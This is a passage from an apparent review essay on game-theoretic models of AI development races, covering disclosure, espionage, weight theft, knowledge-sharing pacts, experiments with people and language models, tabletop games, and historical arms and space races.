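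The models also differ in what teams know about each other. The one-shot models compare races in which teams know the gap between them with races in which they don't. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, teams know their starting positions, and the authors vary how quickly each team learns what the other has done since. A single announcement that two teams are level would tell them the gap, but it wouldn't let either check a month later whether the other was still holding back.

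Even perfect monitoring doesn't guarantee restraint. At λ = 0.9, both teams prefer pacing to racing, but racing is still an equilibrium. If each team expects the other to race whatever it does, pausing only loses it the lead. Racing at this hazard carries a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time, compared with zero for pacing from a tie on the threshold. The model doesn't predict which will happen. Transparency lets teams keep an agreement to pace, but they still have to reach one, or at least come to expect restraint from each other.

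### When one deployment decides everything

Using a different model, Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that even the threat of an enormous disaster need not deter states from deploying an AI first. In the model, two states each decide whether to be the first to deploy. The first to do so safely takes the whole prize, and a disaster hurts both equally.

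Suppose that the AI is worth 50 to the state that deploys it safely, that it is safe with probability s = 0.8, that deploying it costs 10 and that a disaster costs each state 500. The state that deploys first expects

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −70,

while a state that lets its rival deploy first expects −0.2 × 500 = −100. Deploying is a terrible choice, but coming second is worse. The expected cost of the disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison. A state prefers to go first whenever the AI is worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5, however large the disaster would be.

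Deployment has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth at least 137.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 137.5 the suicide region. A worse disaster widens this region. If each state lost 1,000 in a disaster instead of 500, the upper end would rise to 262.5 and the lower end would stay at 12.5.

A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it believes the rival's AI has only a 0.7 probability of being safe, it expects to lose 150 by letting the rival go first. It would then deploy an AI worth nothing to prevent the rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

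The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −70. So if each expects the other to hold back for good, neither wants to deploy, and the prospect of disaster does deter them. This resembles the middle region in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where whether the two sides race depends on what each expects the other to do. Their laggard also ignores the hazard because, like Tan's states, it can't reduce the risk by slowing down. But their leader can, because development at the frontier stops when it pauses.

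Theories of preemption give a reason to doubt that restraint would last in Tan's race. If both states expect one of them to deploy next year, each would rather deploy slightly earlier than come second. Knowing this, each would want to move earlier still, and restraint may end long before deployment is worthwhile in itself. How early it ends depends on when the states expect a deployment and how much safer the AI becomes in the meantime. Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves timing to later research, so the model shows why states might rush but does not prove that they must.

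Tan expects monitoring to have opposite effects early and late in the race. If it shows that a rival is years away from a usable system, the leader can take its time. Near the end, a state that sees its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan argues this in words and does not derive it from the equations, but the argument identifies an important difference from the models with pausing. A successful deployment ends Tan's race, whereas in those models no lead is ever final, so there is always time to respond.

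As a remedy, Tan proposes pairing monitoring with sharing the prize. In the example above, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize for the states to wait until deployment benefited the two of them combined. That would be a lot to ask of a winner, though the share needed would be lower if the disaster were smaller.

Without such a deal, monitoring can sustain restraint only if a rival can notice a broken agreement and respond before the team that broke it gains a decisive advantage. A team with a nearly finished system might need only a few weeks to gain that advantage.

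## When teams choose what to reveal, hide or spy on

In the one-shot race models, the modeller decides what the teams know before they choose anything. The teams in Fudenberg and Koh's later model keep new capabilities secret, but only for a fixed time that they can't change. In reality, companies decide what to publish and states decide whom to spy on. Economists have modelled such choices in innovation races and other contests, but most of these models include no risk of disaster.

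### Revealing a lead so that rivals quit

*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) studies a race for a prize R between two competitors, who must each finish two stages in sequence to win. Work costs c per unit of time. A competitor that works finishes the first stage at rate λ and the second at rate μ, so the stages take 1/λ and 1/μ on average.

Suppose that a laggard in the first stage learns that its rival has reached the second. If it caught up, its position would be worth (μR − c)/(2μ + r), where r is the discount rate. It catches up at a rate λ, so it continues only if

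λ(μR − c)/(2μ + r) ≥ c.

For example, suppose the first stage takes a year on average and the second six months, with no discounting. Work costs $1 billion a year and the prize is $2 billion. Catching up would be worth $0.75 billion to the laggard, but finishing the first stage costs $1 billion on average, so the laggard quits. This raises the leader's expected profit from $1.25 billion to $1.5 billion, so the leader has good reason to prove its progress immediately. If the prize were above $2.5 billion, the laggard would continue anyway.

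If every team that finishes the first stage announces it, a team that hears no announcement knows that its rival is still in the first stage. If teams couldn't make announcements, a team still in the first stage after a year without a winner would think there was a 39% chance that its rival had moved on.

The same reasoning applies to leads of different sizes. Suppose a laggard considers any lead from zero to 12 months equally likely and would give up if it knew the lead was more than seven months. Leaders with more than seven months therefore prove it. The average lead among silent leaders then falls from six months to 3.5, so a silent leader that is six months ahead looks weaker than it is. If laggards try harder the closer they think they are, that leader now wants to prove its lead too, and then so do leaders with smaller and smaller leads. In the end, only those with almost no lead stay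 silent.

This chain of disclosures requires proof that is convincing and has few drawbacks for the team providing it. An AI company may stay silent because the proof would reveal how its model works, or because its government has classified the results. If the laggard knows this, it can't infer much from the company's silence.

News of a rival's progress can also encourage a team that is behind. In another version of the model, nobody knows whether the first stage is possible. Suppose both teams initially give it a 50% chance, and the second stage takes much longer than the first. If they can see each other's progress, their estimate falls to 12% after a year in which both fail. If each team sees only its own failures, its estimate falls to 27%. An announcement that one team has completed the first stage raises the estimate to 100%, which may bring back a team that was about to give up.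 Stafford and Trager likewise suggest that an innovation may give others a reason to race because it proves what is possible.

A lab that announces a breakthrough to discourage its rivals may instead draw more of them into the race. Discouragement is more likely to outweigh this effect late in a race, when everyone believes the goal is achievable and little time remains to catch up.

Bimpikis and colleagues judge the race from the viewpoint of an organiser who wants the innovation quickly, so they count it as a loss when laggards quit. In the example with the $2 billion prize, the race takes 12 months on average if progress is public and 11 if it is secret. They find that an organiser can do better than under either policy by keeping progress secret for set periods and then announcing it. A government that wanted fewer teams working on a dangerous technology might prefer the slower, public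 race.

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several other reasons for disclosure identified in earlier research, including showing commitment to the race, driving out rivals that dislike risk, and publishing a discovery so that nobody else can patent it.

### Hiding a breakthrough so that rivals don't change course

In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) analyze a race in which a firm can benefit from hiding its progress. Two firms want to develop a product, such as a vaccine, and each can use an existing method or look for a faster one.

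Suppose that, on average, developing the product takes a year with the existing method and 2.4 months with a faster one, which takes six months to find. Firm A has just found the faster method and firm B hasn't. If B knows this, it stops looking and uses the existing method, because A will probably finish soon. B then has a 16.7% chance of winning. If B doesn't know, it keeps looking and has only a 14.3% chance, so A is better off when B doesn't know.

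A could instead patent the method and sell B a licence. Both firms could then use it, so the product would arrive sooner and they would spend less. But B would also learn from the patent what A has. B could then refuse the licence and switch to the existing method. This is a better fallback than searching without that knowledge, so A couldn't charge as much for the licence.

If each firm spends $1 billion a year and the law always lets a firm keep using a method it discovered independently, the two choices are worth this much to A:

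| Prize | Patent and license | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $3.30 billion | $3.26 billion |
| $10 billion | $8.30 billion | $8.40 billion |

The two are equal at a prize of $5.8 billion. As the prize grows, a better chance of winning matters more relative to the money saved by finishing sooner. Kim and Poggi find that firms hide their discoveries when the prize is large enough and the law protects independent discoverers strongly enough. With weaker protection, a firm that keeps quiet may lose the right to use its own method if its rival patents the method first.

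In Bimpikis and colleagues' model, the leader reveals its progress because a laggard that learns it is behind will quit. Kim and Poggi's leader hides its progress because the laggard would instead switch to a quicker method. Their laggard never has a reason to quit, since they assume that the existing method is always profitable. A lab deciding whether to reveal a breakthrough would have to guess which way its rivals would react.

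Two inferences about AI seem reasonable, though neither model establishes them. First, if the quicker method is less tested, telling a laggard that it is behind could lead it to deploy something dangerous, like the gambling laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Second, hostile states have no common court to enforce a licence, so a state would probably get less in return for sharing a breakthrough than a firm would.

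### What spying does to the equilibrium

The effect of spying depends partly on whether the target knows about it. The earlier example of two equally capable labs that can take care or hurry shows this. With an enmity of e = 0.2, the payoffs are these, A's first:

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 9, 9 | 6.4, 8 |
| A hurries | 8, 6.4 | 7.2, 7.2 |

Without spying, mutual care and mutual haste are both equilibria. Suppose B has a perfectly reliable source inside A, and A knows this. B will copy A, because matching A's choice is always its best reply. A therefore chooses care, which yields 9, over haste, which yields 7.2. Spying has removed the mutual-haste equilibrium, and both labs benefit.

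If A doesn't know about B's source, the source gives A no reason to be careful. If A expects B to hurry, A hurries, and B sees this and hurries too. Both teams can also end up hurrying if the source sometimes makes mistakes, because if B is certain that A will hurry, it dismisses a report that A is being careful as an error.

Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, let one player buy noisy information about the other's decision before play begins. They characterize every distribution of payoffs possible in equilibrium. In a 1998 version, they relate these outcomes to correlated equilibria, in which players' choices can depend on linked signals, as drivers' choices depend on traffic lights. Spying links simultaneous choices that would otherwise be independent, because the spy's choice depends on what it has learned about the target's.

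*Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) summarizes two effects in Solan and Yariv's work. The spy benefits directly from knowing more, but a target that knows it is being watched can gain a first-mover advantage by committing to an action. In the care-or-hurry example, the result comes entirely from the second effect.

Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano find a similar pattern in *Entry and espionage with noisy signals* (2014). A monopolist can expand its capacity to keep a competitor out of its market, and the competitor spies on the monopolist before deciding whether to enter. If both firms know how accurate the spying is, the monopolist benefits from it, and benefits more as accuracy increases. If only the competitor knows, greater accuracy helps the competitor. A leader that wants to discourage a laggard could also benefit from a spy who confirms its lead, since the laggard would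 trust its own spy more than the leader's announcements.

A spy who works in secret has to avoid giving itself away. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a target that guards what it says because it isn't sure whether anyone is listening. A spy who is listening always waits at first so that the target speaks more openly, then exploits that openness later.

Wang works out how often such a spy should use what it knows. Suppose the target cuts off contact once it thinks the spy guesses correctly more than a quarter of the time. To keep spying indefinitely, the spy has to let about three opportunities pass for each one it takes. This restraint is worthwhile only if the spy values a gain in the next round at more than 82% of the same gain today. Wang's target follows a mechanical rule and doesn't look for suspicious patterns, so a real spy might have to be more careful.

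By the same reasoning, a laggard with stolen weights might avoid releasing a model that matches the leader's, so its public models would make the gap look larger than it is. It would probably stop holding back near the end of the race, when there is little value in saving the secret for later.

### Trading knowledge for a promise not to race

A leader can also offer to share its knowledge with a laggard that agrees to stay out of the race. In Stafford and Trager's model, two states do research until one makes the discovery that completes a transformative AI. Nobody knows which discovery that will be. Each earlier discovery brings a state ordinary benefits, which are greater if the other state lacks it. Research also causes accidents that harm both states.

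Under the proposed pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either breaks the pact, both race from then on. While the pact holds, the leader is certain to build transformative AI first, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state experiments.

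In the paper's main example, research costs 1 per period and produces a discovery 40% of the time. The state that completes the AI gains 1 per period forever, and the other loses 4. The pact holds at a gap of two discoveries but fails at one, and at three or more. How much each state gains or loses by keeping the pact follows from the model's rules:

| Gap in discoveries | Leader's gain | Laggard's gain | Does the pact hold? |
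|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −4.1 | No |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Yes |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 | No |

Stafford and Trager describe a Goldilocks effect. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up the race, while at a gap of three, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather not share its discoveries.

A wide gap doesn't prevent a race in this example because even a laggard hopelessly far behind gains about 3.4 in ordinary benefits from each period of research, more than the cost of 1.25 including accidents. If the ordinary benefits were small enough, a distant laggard would give up without any pact. If the stakes were lower, with the loser losing only 1 per period, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never offer it.

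Paying the laggard to stop researching can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the laggard receives only money, it falls further behind until it is no longer a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing earlier, so the leader has less reason to pay at all. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

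Some pacts can also survive without monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research secretly, but an accident would expose it. Cheating isn't worthwhile when accidents are likely or damaging, or when transformative AI is far off. In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule. If a run of bad luck erases the leader's advantage, the leader has nothing left to hand over, and the pact collapses even though nobody cheated.

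Stafford and Trager model the pact on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union added the guarantees of access after other countries objected to their first draft. But Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

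They don't model theft, but their pact suggests that a leader can't trade knowledge the laggard has already stolen. If a theft brings the two states level, the leader has nothing to offer until it makes another discovery. The laggard may not give much in return for that discovery if it expects to steal it too.

A smaller theft could have the opposite effect. In the example, a theft that cut the gap from three discoveries to two would make a pact possible, because the leader would have more to fear from a race, but one that cut it from two to one would rule a pact out. Even after losing its model weights, a leader might still have something to trade, such as what it has learned about operating the model safely.

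### Shared disasters and recent work on AI

Of these models, only Stafford and Trager's explicitly includes accidents that harm both sides, but its states survive every accident and can be safer only by doing less research. Solan and Yariv's approach could include a disaster in the payoffs, as the care-or-hurry example does, but their results are not about safety.

In the models by Bimpikis and colleagues and by Kim and Poggi, the worst outcome for a firm is wasting its money. The models help predict which firms will keep racing after learning of a rival's progress, but not how carefully they will race. This limitation matters most when a firm discloses its progress to deter rivals. In Bimpikis and colleagues' model, a firm that has fallen behind can only keep working or stop, whereas an AI lab in that position could also cut its safety testing.

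No model from 2025 or 2026 appears to let rivals in an AI race choose what to disclose or whether to spy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) comes closest, but it models signals about intentions rather than capability. A state about to gain a decisive advantage tries to convince its rival that it won't abuse that advantage, because a rival that feared abuse might attack first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats releasing a model as a choice, but it concerns software attacks and defences, not a development race. It finds that a temporary gap in capability protects people better than a public release does, though this is fairly weak evidence because it depends on capability estimates from a panel of language models.

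Other recent work discusses espionage without modelling it as a choice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes it as a state's first step towards disabling a rival's AI project, since saboteurs need to know what to target. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. If rivals can spy on the project, they may keep pace with it, and if they can't, they may attack it. Better security would reduce the first risk but increase the second, so a leader choosing its level of secrecy would have to weigh the two.

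## What experiments, games and historical races show

The models give conflicting results on whether public knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes a race safer. An experiment could help resolve this by letting some participants see a rival's progress and hiding it from others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people behaved when they could all see everything their rival did, so it does not make this comparison.

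### People in a two-company race

The researchers recruited participants online, and 340 finished the experiment. Each played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more money right away. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player earned 0.6. Each unit was worth two pence.

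A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, so players could expect nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner's setback did not hurt the loser.

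The table gives average earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules, and the share of Unsafe choices that participants actually made from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival that is always Safe | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

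When the maximum risk is 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe lose almost everything. But a player who is very slightly less careful than its rival takes the whole prize and runs only a 10% risk, so players are tempted to undercut each other, as in the original race model. This temptation may be why people chose Unsafe more than half the time even in the most dangerous version. When the maximum risk is 10%, there is hardly a dilemma, since two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones.

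Before collecting data, the researchers registered the hypotheses that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the others, but the researchers added it later, and its members differed in other ways. For example, 69% were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In the analysis that adjusts for nationality and other personal differences, the maximum risk has no statistically significant effect.

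Players in all three groups saw their rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position. The groups differed only in the maximum risk. The experiment can therefore test how people respond to a rival's position and behaviour, but not what happens when these become public. A follow-up could test that by hiding the rival's position from half of the pairs, or by revealing it to them only halfway through the race.

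### The rival's last move and the size of the gap

People were much more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the simplest analysis that includes this factor, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

Some of this may be due to differences between pairs. If two players are both reckless, each will often choose Unsafe after the other has, without either responding to the other. The preregistered type of analysis adjusts for this by giving each pair its own general level of recklessness. The estimated effect of the rival's move is less than half as large as in the comparable analysis without this adjustment, and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

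The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each step a player is ahead lowers their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, which would turn a 50% chance into 43%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). It also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. If both have just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is about the same size but reversed, so the player who is ahead is more likely to choose Unsafe again.

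Position may still matter. People who like choosing Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which makes leaders look reckless even if being ahead makes people more careful. The two effects could partly cancel in the data. Giving randomly chosen players a head start could separate the effects, but in this experiment everyone started level.

A gap also means something different here than in the race models, where the leader is ahead because it is better at building the AI. In the experiment, both companies are equally capable, so a player can get a full step ahead only by making two more Unsafe choices than its rival. The laggard is therefore the player who has been more careful. If it then turns to Unsafe development, it may be trying to catch up, or it may be tired of being the only careful one.

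This experiment therefore only slightly supports the theory that laggards are reckless. The players also risked only their own winnings, at most a few pounds, whereas in the theory a laggard that gambles endangers everyone.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this game, with each model racing against a copy of itself. They compared 60 sequences of choices from each model with those of 340 people. These are the shares of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds:

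| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but people varied widely. Pham and colleagues used a program to sort all the sequences into groups with similar choices and positions. It found eleven groups, and human sequences appeared in all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two groups, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

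The models also differed in how they responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. Given the earnings in the first table, two players who could agree on a joint plan would do the same, and a model playing against its own copy may come close to having such a plan. People playing against strangers did not follow this pattern. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every level of risk.

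A statistical model used five factors to predict players' next choices. For people, the rival's last move was the most useful factor, with 48% of the total weight, while the gap had 14%. Even with all five factors, the predictions were only modestly better than chance. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern, but for GPT-5-nano the gap had 44% of the weight and the rival's last move only 4%.

Two of the models also played races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or sharing the lead, which fits the idea that companies that are behind take more risks. But when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because choosing Unsafe helped put companies in the lead, a problem that also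 affects the human data. Position made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe.

The wording of the instructions affected choices much more than the gap did. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk, measured before the race, were almost unrelated to how they played.

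It is also uncertain how well language models follow such a game. Pham and colleagues tested whether an additional model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood it. The model correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a round would change the state of the race. It is small and far from the frontier, so the result is a poor guide to Claude Opus 5. Still, the result means that sensible-looking moves don't prove a model can track who is ahead.

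Every player could see its rival's position, as in the human experiment, so this study doesn't test the effect of publicity either. It does give a reason to distrust future tests that use language models in place of people, because the results could depend on which model the researchers chose and how they described the players.

### Tabletop games with spies

Neither experiment includes theft of model weights, but it is common in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

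Players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. A typical game had eight to 12 players. In each turn, every team picks two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams choose without knowing what the others will do, and they can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

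Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of model weights or secret algorithms among the most common events in all the games. They report that both governments and companies used cyberattacks for espionage, and that a team's success with secret research often depended on whether it could hack others or defend itself. Governments also bribed company employees. These observations come from the facilitators' memories and notes, not a tally of thefts.

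Their account of how games ended is more useful for thinking about theft. Several teams often completed the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, for instance, two systems would both be safe only 64% of the time. So in this game a second finisher adds danger even if it is as careful as the first, whereas in most of the formal models only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

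Either theft or openness could explain why teams finished together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of several companies building the AI after a research breakthrough becomes public. Other games ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. When rivals started negotiating in the last turns, they usually failed to find an arrangement that satisfied both governments, and one side often broke a hastily drafted agreement.

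When all research in these games was public, the companies almost always ended up racing to advance their technology as fast as possible. But companies generally raced in these games anyway. To find out whether openness made racing worse, the facilitators would have had to compare games with public research to similar games in which research stayed secret.

There are several other reasons to treat the games as weak evidence:

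- The three facilitators helped to design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions.
- They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the rest depends on memory.
- The rules give every team a score for "cyber power" and let it act in secret. Players who have such a tool will tend to use it, so frequent theft in the game is not much evidence of frequent theft in reality.
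- Most groups heard of the game by word of mouth, and many players already worked on AI risk or were training to do so. They may have expected a dangerous race and acted one out.

Expert players also make the games more realistic. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. The games can reveal possibilities that a modeller might overlook, such as a state that is losing the race and attacks instead of cutting its own safety, but they can't show how likely those possibilities are.

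### Four cases from history

Real races have high enough stakes, but researchers cannot rerun one such as the Cold War with less secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their formal model with four historical cases, one for each combination of a small or large capability gap and private or public knowledge of capabilities. For each case, they rate how much risk the laggard took.

Under private information, weak teams take the most risks. A team far behind a capable leader must be fairly weak, so risk should rise with the gap between them. Under public information, risk should fall as the gap grows, because teams compete hardest when they know they are close.

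| Case | Gap | Knowledge | Risk according to the paper | What the case measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile race | Large | Private | High | Number of missiles |
| Space race | Small | Public | High | Speed and spending |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Small | Private | Low | Whether others joined the race |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Public | Low | Whether states started a weapons programme |

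**The missile race.** In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. But the Americans hurried to build their own rather than give up. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while they had 40.

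Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims to be ahead. But those claims were false, so it couldn't have proved them. Honest disclosure might instead have calmed the Americans by showing them that they were ahead.

The case also fits the model of private information badly, because teams in that model have accurate beliefs about what is likely. The Americans had a specific estimate of the gap, and it was wrong even about who was ahead. Learning that they were far ahead doesn't seem to have slowed them much, since they went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965. Some of these may have been on order before they learned it.

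**The space race.** Before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, each side knew that the other had a satellite programme. But the US underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. The launch surprised American policymakers, and Eisenhower made the delayed Vanguard satellite project a priority again. An American launch attempt failed in December, and the first success followed in January 1958, four months after Sputnik.

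Of the four cases, this one most resembles a leader discovering that a rival has caught up. Sputnik revealed a capability that the Soviet Union already had, and the American response was fast. But the response might have been just as fast if the gap had been larger. This case is also hard to separate from the missile race, which involved the same two countries in the same month. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a long way, so Sputnik was public evidence about Soviet missiles too. The paper nevertheless counts one race as public and the other as private.

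South Africa ran a secret nuclear weapons programme from 1971. It had its first weapon in 1979, built five more, and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it, but other countries didn't know how far the programme had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit this secrecy with preventing a race.

It isn't clear which countries the small gap was between. South Africa was very far behind the United States and the Soviet Union, but well ahead of rivals that had no weapons of their own. If the gap was large, the model would predict high risk under private information, and the case would count against the model. The absence of a race is also weak evidence of how carefully South Africa handled its nuclear material.

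**The Non-Proliferation Treaty.** Most states know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. These include states such as Argentina and Brazil that have much of the technical ability. Emery-Xu and colleagues see North Korea as an exception, which they attribute to high enmity.

Public knowledge of the gap may contribute to this restraint, but states that seek nuclear weapons also risk severe retaliation, and the treaty rewards those that don't with civilian nuclear technology. Either the risk or the reward alone could be enough to explain the restraint. Several states already had nuclear weapons by the time the treaty existed, so a newcomer was no longer competing to be first. Competitors might behave quite differently in a race where the winner takes nearly everything.

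### Speed and spending are not safety

None of these four cases measures how much care a state takes, which is what the model is about. A country that builds missiles faster may be skipping safety checks, or it may be spending more money and checking just as much. In the race models, a team can go faster only by giving up safety, but a real country can also spend more to go faster, at least for a while. From 1964 to 1966, for example, the United States spent over 4% of its federal budget on its space agency, NASA.

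Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in a note that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races. They cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as evidence that it did carry risks. But Challenger was lost in 1986, long after Americans had walked on the Moon, so it is poor evidence of how Sputnik affected safety. A failed rocket launch also harms few people outside the programme, unlike the shared disaster in the model.

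The table has only one case for each combination, so it couldn't confirm the model even if every classification were right. The paper reasonably calls the cases illustrations. They show that real events can be described in the model's terms, but someone with a different theory could probably have found four cases that fit it too.

Two other episodes in the paper give more direct evidence about safety. One is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which operated in secret, in closed cities left off most maps. A leak from one of its laboratories caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite reports that Soviet biologists put performance before safety partly because they feared that the United States would catch up. If so, the programme took dangerous shortcuts without any public news that its rival was close. The episode can't show whether such news would have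 led it to take more.

The other is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. One of its physicists, Edward Teller, feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. The team's safety calculations showed that this was very improbable, but some of the scientists were still worried when they tested the first bomb.

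Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the hurry to build the atomic bomb partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. They quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Accurate public knowledge of how far Germany lagged behind might well have made the race safer, or prevented it.

They also give the project as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would have a bomb. By 1944 spending had risen to 0.4% of national income and the scientists had stopped publishing. This fits the prediction that teams take fewer precautions when success looks more certain, but we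 would also expect a government to spend more on a project once it seemed likely to work, even without a rival.

The Manhattan Project's leaders kept hurrying even after they learned that Germany was a weak rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who wrote that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then the project had money, staff and a plan, and its leaders could see other uses for a bomb.

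## What happens when a theft that erases a lead is revealed

No published formal model appears to cover both a theft of model weights and its discovery. Fudenberg and Koh survey earlier models of AI races in their September 2026 paper, and none of those they list includes theft. The existing models can still be applied to a theft by changing the gap between rivals partway through the race. The risks in this section were calculated this way, not taken from published results, and they depend on the values chosen.

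Suppose the leader (the "victim") is ahead by D, and both teams know it. The laggard then steals the victim's weights, which cuts the gap to d. After the theft, both teams choose their safety levels.

### An unnoticed theft and a public one

In the original race model from *Racing to the precipice*, where the highest score always wins, the leader's safety is the known gap, D, divided by enmity, e. If D is less than e, the risk before the theft is therefore 1 − D/e.

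A victim that never notices the theft stays at the safety level D/e. The thief's capability is now only d below the victim's, so it wins with any safety level below D/e − d. Winning is then worth almost D/e − d to the thief, while losing is worth (1 − e)D/e, which equals D/e − D. Since d is smaller than D, overtaking pays, however little the theft has narrowed the gap. The thief wins, and the risk is

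1 − (D/e − d) = 1 − D/e + d.

If the theft is common knowledge, both teams know that the gap is d. The victim lowers its safety to d/e and still wins, with a risk of 1 − d/e. Making the theft public therefore raises the risk if

1 − d/e > 1 − D/e + d, which simplifies to d < D/(1 + e).

For example, let e = 0.8 and D = 0.6. The victim's safety before the theft is 0.75, so the risk is 25%. The turning point is 0.6/1.8, or about 0.33.

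| Gap left after the theft, d | Risk if unnoticed | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 50% |

The two columns move in opposite directions. A thief that has caught up completely can win with almost the same safety as the unsuspecting victim, so its safety rises from 0.15 to nearly 0.75. A thief that is still 0.4 behind has to cut its safety to 0.35 to win. Revealing the theft stops the thief from winning by surprise, but the victim also learns how little lead it has left. The second effect is larger when d is small.

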